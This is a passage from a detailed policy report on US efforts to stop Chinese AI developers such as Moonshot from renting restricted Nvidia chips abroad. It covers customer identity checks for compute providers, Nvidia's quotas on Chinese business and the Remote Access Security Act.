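Kratsios did not identify the Thai party, and it was still unnamed when Bloomberg reported on the matter in August. No Thai company or agency appears to have responded publicly. The post gave a Thai operator little to respond to, since it did not include the operator's name, a site or a number of chips. If an intermediary had signed the contract, the operator might not have known that Moonshot was using its chips.

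### The servers in Qingyang

A November 2026 Bloomberg article, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), describes a deal for a different set of chips. Financing documents described an August deal in which Moonshot would rent 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in western China. At eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips. The price was $64.8 million, or about $2 million a server, which Bloomberg estimated was roughly 350% above the going rate in the United States.

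The servers belonged to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a drone distributor. It had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and the documents do not show where that company got them. Moonshot disputed the documents and denied any business relationship with Lingmeixin. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Nvidia and Super Micro said they do not do business with the companies involved.

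These servers do not support Kratsios's accusation directly, because Moonshot allegedly rented them the month after he made it. Moonshot also could not have used them to train K3, which was already out. But if the documents are accurate, Moonshot was willing to pay several times the American price for chips inside China, and it would have saved a great deal by renting abroad at ordinary prices.

The deal also shows that a rental can depend on smuggling. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had a US licence for the Qingyang servers. If no one did, the servers were in a country where they were not allowed, so a location check could have flagged them.

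### BIS lists the countries

A few days after Kratsios's post, BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing how Chinese AI firms get access to Nvidia chips overseas. According to Stanciuc, they were listing countries where black markets physically move restricted chips into China and, separately, countries where Chinese firms use the chips remotely. Remote access was still lawful when the review began, and enforcement offices do not usually survey lawful conduct.

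The staff thus separated the two activities that Kratsios had joined in one sentence. A country could belong on both lists. Malaysia, for example, hosts Megaspeed data centers that reportedly have Chinese tenants, and investigators also suspect that chips were moved out of the country.

BIS would still need operators' contracts and payment records to find the remote tenants. It could use a list of countries only to decide where to look, since the list would include any country with a Chinese tenant, whether it had one or a hundred.

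Stanciuc attributes the timing of the review to a run of strong Chinese models. Commerce had known about offshore rental for years and had shelved a draft rule, prompted by fears of diversion, that would have limited chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. K3 seems to have changed the politics of the issue more than the facts. Three months after the review became public, BIS issued its rule on data centers that serve Chinese firms.

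### How much did rented chips contribute to K3?

Moonshot's largest known source of computing power is a cluster of about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, one of its main investors. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot trained K3 on this cluster, according to The Next Web. Several sources identified the chips as H200s. Alibaba denied supplying H200s and declined to say which chips were involved, but it did not deny the arrangement.

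If they were H200s, a rough calculation suggests that they could have trained K3 without any Blackwells. Training takes about six operations per token for every parameter the model uses, and very large models usually use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Suppose that K3 used 100 billion parameters per token and learned from 30 trillion tokens. The training run would take

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

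An H200 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 20,000 H200s would finish training in about 26 days. The real run may have been several times larger, and developers also need chips for experiments before the final run and further training after it. Still, the cluster was large enough that the Blackwells may have saved Moonshot time without being essential.

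The location of Alibaba's chips is unclear, so offshore chips could have supplied anything from a small part of K3's training to nearly all of it. Since January 2026 BIS has considered applications to sell H200s to users in China, so Alibaba could have had some there lawfully. But Alibaba is also one of the largest tenants of data centers in Southeast Asia, and The Next Web notes that Chinese cloud companies have sometimes rented restricted chips abroad and leased the capacity to customers at home. If Alibaba sublet chips to Moonshot this way, an operator in Malaysia that checked its customer carefully would have found Alibaba and might never have heard of Moonshot.

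Efficient methods also contributed. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) attributes K3 to months of work on its architecture and training techniques, which Moonshot's chief executive, Zhilin Yang, discussed at an Nvidia conference in March. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes K3 as approaching the leading American systems with comparatively limited computing resources.

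Chips still matter as methods improve, because better methods let a developer get more out of each chip, which makes every additional chip more valuable. Moonshot was seeking more Blackwells for K4, a much larger successor to K3, according to The Information. It was also short of chips to run K3, and had to suspend new subscriptions because so many people signed up after the release.

Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 contained anything distilled from Fable 5, and researchers disagreed about whether the two models' release dates made distillation possible, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). If it happened, distillation would explain part of K3's performance without any extra chips, which is why *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, warns that it could undercut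 the chip controls.

### What Moonshot would lose without overseas chips

The best public evidence that Moonshot depends on offshore chips is a forecast from November 2026. People familiar with the matter said the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

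The forecast gives a rough idea of how much of Moonshot's capacity is abroad. If the interval between releases depended only on computing power, losing a share *f* of that power would multiply the interval by 1/(1 − *f*), so a doubling would mean that half the capacity was overseas. Some of the work between releases does not depend on chips, which would make the share higher. If only three of the six months depended on computing power, those three would have to become nine for the interval to double, which would require losing two thirds of the capacity. But K4 is to be much larger than K3, and if the forecast allows for that, part of the delay would come from the model's size and the overseas share could be below half.

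An overseas share of around half is plausible. If Alibaba's 20,000 chips are H200s in China and make up all of Moonshot's domestic capacity, an equal amount of computing power abroad would take about 8,000 Blackwells, or 111 racks of 72. That is only about half the number of chips in Datasection's contracts for Inzai and Sydney. But a share that large would make Moonshot unusually dependent on renting abroad, since the Institute for Progress estimated that remote access supplied little more than a fifth of the computing power available to China as a whole.

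The sources are anonymous, so their motives are harder to judge. Anyone who wanted Washington to relax its rule would have reason to stress the harm to American sellers more than the harm to Chinese companies, while supporters of the rule would welcome a forecast that it will work. Moonshot plans to list its shares in Hong Kong early in 2027, so it has little to gain from telling investors that its releases may slow down.

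Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, faces a shorter delay. It had hoped to finish training and release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026. A person familiar with the matter told the same newspaper that the new restrictions could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The model was behind schedule before the new restrictions, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation.

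Z.AI has also found a partial substitute for computing power. In November it released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models roughly three to four times its size. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* is more pessimistic about the industry's prospects, but the delays reported so far are only months long. An extra six months between releases would still put Moonshot at a disadvantage, because its American competitors would probably release several new models in that time.

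## Identity checks by cloud providers and chip sellers

A provider can find out who is renting its chips by asking the customer and verifying the answers. Banks call this a know-your-customer (KYC) check. Researchers proposed such checks for cloud companies in 2023, after reports that Chinese companies were renting chips they could not buy.

### The cases of 2023 and 2024

In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a Chinese speech recognition company on the Entity List, was renting access to Nvidia's A100 chips. The listing did not cover rentals. The United States had restricted A100 exports to China only a few months earlier, so the chips may have reached China lawfully before the restriction.

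In August 2024 Reuters found more cases in public tender documents, in which Chinese state-linked bodies announce what they want to buy. At least 11 Chinese entities had sought restricted US technology or cloud services in the previous year, according to Verdict's summary. Four of them named Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which they reached through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University, for example, spent about $28,000 on an AWS account with access to A100 and H100 chips. Sichuan University was buying access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. These purchases were much smaller than INF Tech's $100 million cluster.

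Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld noted in *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals* that giving access to export-controlled chips through the cloud broke no US rule. AWS said it complies with all applicable US laws, according to Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud*.

The universities named themselves and the services they wanted in public documents. AWS may not have known about them because its direct customers were the intermediaries. But the intermediaries were also Chinese, so if any rule had required even a simple check on direct customers, that check would have raised questions.

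### How a check works

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted banks' procedures to companies that rent out computing power. Combined with the headquarters test in US chip rules, their list gives a check with seven steps:

1. Legal identity: the provider gets the customer's registered name, address, proof of incorporation and tax number, and compares them with government registers.
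2. Beneficial owners: the provider identifies the people who ultimately own or control the customer. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition, which covers anyone who owns at least 25% or exercises substantial control.
3. Ultimate parent: the provider follows the chain of ownership to the company at the top and establishes where it has its headquarters.
4. Payment: the provider finds out whose account the money comes from and how the customer is funded.
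5. Intended use: the customer describes its project in general terms, and the provider compares the description with the size and type of cluster ordered.
6. Resale: the customer says whether anyone else will use the chips, and the provider checks those users as well.
7. Renewed checks: the provider looks again if the customer changes owners, orders much more capacity or uses the chips in an unexpected way.

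A company's beneficial owner can be a national of one country while its ultimate parent is headquartered in another. INF Tech is headquartered in Shanghai, but its founder is a US citizen, so its beneficial owner is American if he controls the company. First Plus, the investor in Datasection, is a Singapore company with a Chinese owner. A provider that checked only the owners' nationality might accept INF Tech and reject a tenant like First Plus, which is the opposite of the result under the headquarters test.

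Customers can also structure their ownership to stay below the 25% threshold. Someone who owns 60% of a company that owns 40% of the customer has an indirect stake of 24%. The provider would then have to show that this person exercises substantial control, which is harder than reading a share register.

Suppose the operator in Jakarta receives an order for 1,000 servers from a company in Singapore. If the company is a subsidiary of a Shanghai firm, its ownership records should lead to the parent. If it is an independent reseller working for the Shanghai firm, neither its ownership records nor its payments, which come from its own bank account, will reveal the connection. The operator will learn about the Shanghai firm only if it asks about resale and gets a truthful answer.

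### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require full checks only for customers that use enough computing power to train a leading AI model. They suggested a threshold of about the amount used to train models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, with regular reviews. Providers could measure a customer's computing use without looking at its data, because they already bill by the chip-hour and know how many operations each chip can perform.

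Researchers commonly estimate that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. INF Tech's 2,304 chips, at 40% of their maximum speed, would reach that total in roughly 100 days. Egan and Heim also proposed warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, which INF would reach after about 50 and 80 days. A provider would rarely have to wait that long, since customers who want thousands of chips usually negotiate with its sales staff first.

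The provider would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. A customer might count as high-risk because of unclear funding, directors with ties to a country of concern, or large flows of data to such a country. The provider could still serve a customer it had reported. Egan and Heim recommended requiring a licence only for large customers on the Entity List, which would have covered iFlytek but not INF Tech.

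They argued against banning all Chinese customers because a ban could take business from American cloud companies and push China to develop its own technology. They also saw an advantage in renting chips rather than selling them, since a provider can cut off a customer at any time. That advantage is smaller for training, because a customer that is cut off keeps any model it has already downloaded.

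A fixed threshold would also have become outdated quickly. A rough calculation puts the final training run of Moonshot's K3 at 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the level of GPT-4, a much weaker model. Moonshot might still have crossed the threshold, since Egan and Heim estimate that a developer's total computing use, including experiments, is two to four times that of the final run.

### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

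The US government proposed its own identity checks for cloud customers in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal's main purpose was to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names. It would have required US cloud providers to collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, contact details and network addresses. They would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and keep the records for two years after an account closed.

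Under the proposal, US providers could have worked only with foreign resellers that ran equivalent checks, and would have had 30 days to drop any that did not. Providers would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, and to identify that customer. The customer could normally have continued training.

These rules might have revealed the universities that used AWS through intermediaries. They would not have applied to Indosat, Datasection or Megaspeed, because they covered only US providers and their resellers. The department also proposed to exclude the foreign subsidiaries of US providers, after companies argued that covering them would exceed the president's order. Whether the rules covered Oracle's deal with Tencent in Southeast Asia could therefore have depended on which Oracle company signed the contract.

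The proposal's definition of a beneficial owner was another weakness for chip controls. It covered only individuals, and the minimum data that providers had to collect did not include the headquarters of the customer's ultimate parent. A provider could therefore have complied fully without collecting the information the headquarters test requires.

In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, supported the proposal's aim but thought the measures would be ineffective. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the proposal's parts on AI training and foreign resellers, but his own 2021 order, which called for the identity checks, stayed in force. As of March 2025 the department had not finalized the proposal, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department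 of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

### What later rules asked about remote users

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 focused on the chips' buyers. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, it sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies had the best access, arms-embargoed countries and Macau had the worst, and all other countries faced caps on purchases. Companies could avoid some of the limits if BIS approved them in advance as "validated end users". Operators that applied had to tell BIS about their customers, so officials could ask about a Chinese tenant before the chips shipped.

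Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand were in the middle tier. Japan and Australia were among the close allies, so the rule would have restricted Datasection's reported rentals to Tencent there much less than INF Tech's reported rentals in Jakarta.

The rule would also have required a company that trained a model abroad on US chips to get a licence before sending the weights to China, if the training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Models whose weights the developer publishes were exempt. K3 would probably have fallen below the threshold and also qualified for the exemption.

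On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and published guidance for exporters. In the guidance, BIS warned about remote users only in connection with military-intelligence and weapons work, so a supplier with no reason to suspect such work did not have to identify who was renting the chips.

BIS also listed warning signs, most of which concerned the buyer and its building. They included a customer that had bought no advanced chips before October 2022, and a lack of evidence that the data center had the power and cooling to run the chips. These signs help detect smugglers, who may not have a working data center. But a new cloud company with a real data center could trigger the first sign regardless of who rented its chips. Datasection, which used to sell marketing services, probably would have triggered it.

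According to the law firm Baker Botts, BIS expected in 2025 to complete separate KYC rules for chip factories and packaging companies. Those checks would help establish whom a factory is making chips for, several steps before anyone rents them out.

The government did not replace the Diffusion Rule for more than a year. Commerce sent a draft rule to other agencies in February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. An official said it had never been more than a draft. The government's regulatory agenda had promised a "more streamlined framework", as quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

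The January 2026 licence conditions for H200-class chips explicitly mentioned remote access, but they applied to chips going to China. The buyer must have know-your-customer (KYC) procedures that prevent unauthorized remote use. A Chinese cloud company can still rent the chips to ordinary Chinese customers, so the condition mainly excludes particular users, such as the armed forces. American officials must rely largely on the Chinese company to apply it.

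| Measure | Who had to check | What it asked about remote users | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal, January 2024 | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Identity, owners, payment, large training runs | Not final by March 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Exporters and approved data center operators | Customers of operators seeking approval; export of some weights | Never enforced |
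| BIS guidance, May 2025 | Exporters and other suppliers | Known military-intelligence or weapons use | Guidance under existing law |
| H200 conditions, January 2026 | Exporters and buyers in China | Procedures against unauthorized remote access | In force for case-by-case licences |

None of these gave an independent operator in Malaysia or Indonesia a general duty to find out whether an ordinary commercial tenant was Chinese. Section 744.24 changed that with its own due diligence requirements.

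### Nvidia's limit on Chinese business

In 2026 Nvidia drew up a white list of approved buyers in Asia and left off more than half of its customers there, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list*. The article points out that an honest operator could lose its place over a shareholder it cannot easily explain. It would then have to reapply without knowing the criteria, which Nvidia has not published.

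After the white list of buyers, Nvidia's next measure concerned the customers who rent from those buyers. On 3 November the Financial Times, citing five sources, reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) says the limit covered only new contracts and that Nvidia's sales staff passed it on by word of mouth. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report at the time. *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (Radar Digital, 2026) describes the limit as global but says it was unclear whether it was mandatory.

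Such a quota lets an operator rent more chips to Chinese companies as it grows, whereas a ban would allow none. An operator with 10,000 chips could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies, and one with 100,000 could rent 49,000. To keep 15,080 chips rented to Tencent, Datasection would need to rent about 15,700 to non-Chinese customers.

A quota also requires less information than a ban. An operator that knows 70% of its business is non-Chinese can comply with a quota without identifying its other customers. Under a ban, it has to identify those customers too, because a single hidden Chinese tenant would be a breach.

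Counting revenue instead of chips can change whether an operator meets the quota. Suppose an operator rents 6,000 older chips to Chinese companies at $1.60 an hour each and 4,000 newer ones to other customers at $3.40. Non-Chinese customers then account for 59% of its revenue but 40% of the chips it rents out. The Financial Times described the quota as a share of services sold, while *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a share of chips rented.

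Stan's later article also reports that some sellers went further after the US rule took effect on 19 November. Two people told CNBC that companies selling Nvidia's chips now refused to supply neoclouds that would rent any of the capacity to Chinese companies. In effect, these sellers imposed their own ban on Chinese tenants for new chips. Nvidia did not immediately respond to CNBC.

By the end of the month, Nvidia was also requiring neoclouds to identify their customers and state how much capacity each needed before it allocated any chips. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, attributes this to The Information. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement.

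A customer list from Indosat in 2024 should have included INF Tech. Nvidia is in a strong position to demand such lists while operators want more chips than it can supply. But Nvidia still relies on operators to list their customers honestly, and a list of direct customers may contain only resellers.

### Shell companies, resellers and reluctant operators

Banks have checked customers' identities for decades, and their experience suggests that rules achieve little without enforcement. Egan and Heim write that US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. For a cloud company, a penalty of that size would be tiny compared with a contract like Datasection's $406 million order.

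Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers split their money into smaller amounts, a practice called structuring. A company could try the same with computing power by renting from several providers and staying below the threshold at each.

Structuring is harder for a large training run, which works best in a single cluster. A company could more easily split up experiments or the work of answering users' questions. Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare their customer lists using cryptographic methods that reveal only the names they have in common. This comparison would not help if the customer used a different company name with each provider, and providers would need legal advice on whether competition law allows it.

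Shell companies are a more serious problem, because they can hide the customer's identity at any scale. In an experiment published in 2012, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards required these firms to identify their clients, but in 48% of the replies the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any. The experiment did not test banks or cloud providers, but both may rely on the documents such firms produce.

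Egan and Heim hoped that a new US register of beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. Even a complete US register would have been little help with a reseller in Tokyo or Singapore.

Each additional company in the chain is another that might not pass on the final customer's name. Datasection's partner supplied servers to the final customer through Inno Japan, Datasection and NowNaw. If each of those three companies had an 80% chance of passing on the right name, the partner would have had only about a 51% chance of learning it (0.8³ = 0.51). Inno Japan and NowNaw also shared a representative director, so asking both would have helped little if that director wanted to keep the name secret.

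Cloud providers have an advantage over banks, which may have millions of customers, because few companies want thousands of advanced chips. Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators could carry out spot checks on these companies. An investigator could have asked how NowNaw, a reseller with about $69,000 in capital, could commit to paying hundreds of millions of dollars, and who was backing it. To give a convincing answer, NowNaw would have had to mention its customer.

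In the best documented cases, the operators had little need to investigate their tenants. Indosat knew who its tenant was, and Datasection apparently did too. Both could have carried out a know-your-customer (KYC) check and still rented out the chips, because no rule required them to refuse. KYC matters more once rules restrict Chinese tenants, but those rules also give an operator that wants the business more reason not to look closely.

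Ignoring strong warning signs is not a legal defense, but prosecutors still need evidence of what the operator ignored. A complicit operator, like the one Megaspeed's accusers describe, could complete every form correctly and keep the real customer's name out of the files. Egan and Heim propose paying employees who report violations, which could also help in such cases.

### Cost, privacy and lost customers

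Providers objected to the cost of the 2024 proposal even before the Commerce Department published the details. The department's own estimate was low, at about 20 minutes of a manager's time, or $39, to check each new account, and $9,440 for a company to design its procedures. It estimated the total annual cost of running the checks at between $78,000 and $71.5 million, mainly because it did not know whether the rules would affect 25 companies or 1,837.

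Spending in the financial sector suggests that serious checks cost much more. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. A checker can look up a company in a register in twenty minutes, but tracing the customers of a Japanese reseller would take longer.

Egan and Heim's threshold answers much of this objection because it limits the expensive checks to the largest customers. A $100,000 investigation of the tenant behind Datasection's first order would cost 0.025% of the contract's value. It would not be worth spending that much to investigate a university that spends $28,000.

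Privacy is a weaker objection to identity checks than to monitoring what customers do, because a provider can identify a company's owners without seeing its code or data. Commerce also dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers after providers' customers and others said this would be burdensome. Egan and Heim accept that providers cannot easily verify a customer's stated purpose, particularly when "confidential computing" prevents them from seeing the customer's data.

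Business secrecy is harder to dismiss. Datasection gave it as the reason for using a partner, and a competitor could learn a lot from a list of who rents how many chips. When Nvidia collects such lists, it learns about its customers' customers while also deciding who gets scarce chips. The lists would be safer with a regulator that has a legal duty of confidentiality.

The objection about lost customers has become more concrete. In 2021 companies warned Commerce that foreign customers might move to providers based outside the United States. Egan and Heim shared that concern and wanted other countries to adopt similar checks. In *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, Udinmwen (2026) quoted a reaction to the 51% limit Nvidia had announced to partners: "It will definitely hurt business".

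Stan reports that thousands of B300 chips went up for sale after the November rule, many meant for data centers with Chinese customers. B300 rental prices fell about 7% in a month, and Asian operators began looking for American tenants. Those losses come mainly from restricting Chinese customers, since an identity check alone does not exclude anyone. The modest price drop also suggests that other customers are taking up much of the capacity.

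The Next Web warns that excluding Asian buyers will send business to suppliers with fewer compliance demands, increasingly Chinese chipmakers. Those chipmakers can take only a small part of that business for now, because they produce far less than Nvidia. The risk will grow as their production increases, and operators with unexplained shareholders may be among the first to switch.

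## The Remote Access Security Act

An operator can learn from a know-your-customer check that its tenant is Chinese, but whether that tenant may use the chips depends on the law. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS express power to regulate such use. The House of Representatives passed its version, H.R. 2683, in January 2026. The Senate version, S. 3519, had not become law by early December, though its main idea may become law through the annual defense bill.

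### What the bill would change

BIS's power over chips comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the President control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items, and the President has delegated this power to BIS, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access as a fourth activity throughout the 2018 law. BIS could then write rules on remote access, issue licences for it and punish people who went ahead without one.

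Both the tenant and the operator could be liable, because the bill covers providing remote access as well as using it. The 2018 law's penalties would apply, with up to 20 years in prison for willful violations and civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. For a contract the size of Datasection's $406 million order, the maximum civil fine would be $812 million.

### How the two versions define remote access

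The House's *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person using an item under US jurisdiction from a different location, through a network. The access must be at least negligent, though criminal liability would still require the higher standard of intent in existing law. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

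The text does not explain what counts as a separate location. The four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of training data might not have been using remote access if they worked inside the data center.

The House bill adds no definition of "foreign person", so the definition in the 2018 law applies. It covers individuals who are not US citizens, permanent residents or protected refugees, and companies that are not incorporated or organized to do business in the United States. A Japanese carmaker and Tencent would therefore both be foreign persons, but a Chinese group's Delaware subsidiary would not.

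The Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) uses a narrower term, "foreign person of concern", which covers the governments of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea, companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in those countries, and people under those governments' jurisdiction. The carmaker would be free to rent, but ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary would still be covered.

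Even a cosponsor of the bill has mixed up the two versions. Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that the bill covered foreign persons of concern from the four countries (Congressional Record, 2026), but that wording is only in the Senate text.

Neither version defines "serious risk", but the Senate text gives examples:

- training an AI model that makes weapons of mass destruction much easier to build, automates cyberattacks or evades human control by deception
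- using tools designed mainly for offensive cyber operations
- conducting surveillance designed mainly to undermine human rights.

The Senate text also requires that use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk, while the House text requires only that it "could pose" one. INF Tech's declared plans, financial analysis and drug discovery, match none of the examples. The examples are not a complete list, so BIS might still cover INF by pointing to what others had done with the same kind of chip. INF would have a better chance of contesting that under the Senate wording.

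### Why it is not a ban

As Freshfields points out, the House bill leaves it to later BIS regulations to specify which items, countries and licence requirements a control would cover. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) therefore overstates the bill's effect when it says the bill "would prohibit" foreign entities from getting remote access to controlled items without a BIS licence.

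If the bill had become law in January 2026 and BIS had done nothing, Indosat could have kept renting to INF Tech as before. BIS could also have chosen a narrow rule, such as one requiring a licence only for clusters above a certain size. Baker McKenzie infers from the need for a risk determination that some cloud services might never face restrictions.

The bill's requirements are modest. Commerce would have to keep Congress informed about planned rules on remote access, including the risk they address and their likely economic effects, but would not need Congress's approval. The Senate version also requires a public report within a year on topics such as privacy, compliance costs and the speed of licensing. BIS's new authority would expire after ten years under the Senate version, while the House version sets no end date.

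### Does BIS need a new law?

BIS has treated cloud computing as outside its rules since the 2009 advisory opinion. That opinion interpreted BIS's own regulations, which the agency can rewrite. It is less clear whether the 2018 law lets BIS regulate remote access, because the law refers to exports, reexports and transfers.

Section 744.24, which BIS issued without the bill, avoids part of this problem by requiring licences for the chips instead of the access. Shipping a chip to Indonesia is an export under any interpretation, and BIS has long made licences depend on what an item will be used for. The legal basis would be weaker for chips already in Jakarta. BIS could argue that a new Chinese tenant changes the chips' end use, and its regulations treat a change in end use as an in-country transfer. The operator could answer that the end use had always been renting out computing power.

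In court, that operator could quote the bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, who told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Judges might give this little weight, since a speech in 2026 does not settle what Congress meant in 2018. But US courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws in 2024. The 2018 law also shields export rules from most ordinary court challenges, so a judge might consider the question only if a company contested a penalty.

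The bill would make the clearest difference for data centers inside the United States. A company in Shanghai that rents servers in Virginia is using chips that nobody has exported, so chip export rules do not obviously apply. Both versions of the bill would let BIS regulate that rental.

### Which cloud services the Senate text covers

S. 3519 covers only infrastructure as a service, one of three types of cloud service defined by NIST, the US standards agency. In this type, the customer rents processors and storage and installs its own software. With platform as a service, the provider also runs the operating system and tools, and the customer brings its programs and data. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished application, such as an email program or a chatbot.

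IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* calls this too narrow, because a company that can't rent bare servers could train the same model on a managed platform. IAPS wants the Senate Banking Committee to add platforms, including any managed service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. IAPS would keep the Senate's limit to the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of controlled items, so that the authority would not cover ordinary goods and software.

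The Senate wording would probably have been enough for the known cases, which mostly involve large blocks of servers, but an operator could change its product to escape a rule. Suppose Indosat installed software that took INF's code and data, chose the servers and returned the finished weights. The chips and the tenant would be the same, but Indosat could say that it now sold a platform. IAPS's change would prevent this with little downside, since BIS would still have to find a serious risk before acting.

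The House text has no such limit and appears to cover finished applications too. IAPS notes that this could give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models, where the limits of its power are already uncertain. Commerce had sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on controls meant for military intelligence and did not make clear whether using a model online counted as exporting it, but Anthropic shut off access anyway. IAPS suggests that Congress could use the bill to define what BIS may do about online access to models. That question is much larger than who may rent chips abroad, and it could slow down a bill that most members support because of chips.

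### From the House to the defense bill

The House passed the first *Remote Access Security Act* (2024) on 9 September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Lawler introduced H.R. 2683 on 7 April 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 51 to 0 two days later, according to Open States, which tracks legislation. The full House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Nobody spoke against it in the debate that day.

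The definition of remote access has changed several times. The 2024 text applied only to items on the Commerce Control List. The new bill did not include that limit when Lawler introduced it.

| Version | Items | Users | Means of access | Risk test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, 2024 | Commerce Control List | Foreign persons | Any network connection | Use "may pose a serious risk" |
| H.R. 2683 as introduced, April 2025 | Any item under US jurisdiction | Foreign persons | Any network connection, or other access that Commerce specified | None |
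| H.R. 2683 as passed, January 2026 | Any item under US jurisdiction | Foreign persons | Any network connection | Commerce determines that use "could pose" a serious risk |
| S. 3519, December 2025 | Commerce Control List | Foreign persons of concern | Infrastructure services | Commerce determines that use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |

Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the Senate version with Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons and Republican Tom Cotton. It went to the Banking Committee, as did the House bill.

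The Remote Access Security Act's best chance of passing in late 2026 was as part of the annual defense bill, though it was not an obvious candidate for inclusion at first. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export control measures to the defense bill, namely the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. By November, after the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, lawmakers were pressing for at least four chip bills, according to *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (Reuters, 2026).

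Remote access then returned in another bill, Senator Jim Banks's AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that the bill also addresses Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centers, in language that McCormick backed. House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the act in the defense bill, and Tim Scott's approval on 3 December removed the last obstacle. A few days later, Banks said that export control legislation from McCormick, Cotton and a third senator was "baked into" his bill, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

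House Republicans published a text of the defense bill on 8 December. RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, reported that the bill requires Commerce to refuse licences for the most advanced chips to companies in China and other countries of concern, and caps shipments of certain chips to China and Macau at half the number shipped to US customers. Both provisions concern sales, and RIA Novosti's report does not mention remote access. Based on earlier accounts, McCormick's language is probably in the package, but those accounts do not show how closely it follows S. 3519. The wording matters because a provision limited to infrastructure services would leave open the gap that IAPS identified.

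### The case for restricting rentals

Representative Bill Huizenga summarized the supporters' argument to the House as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." In a statement from Senator McCormick's office (2025), Wyden objected that foreign countries could get around export bans "just by accessing servers over the internet". FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, also calls the cloud loophole "real".

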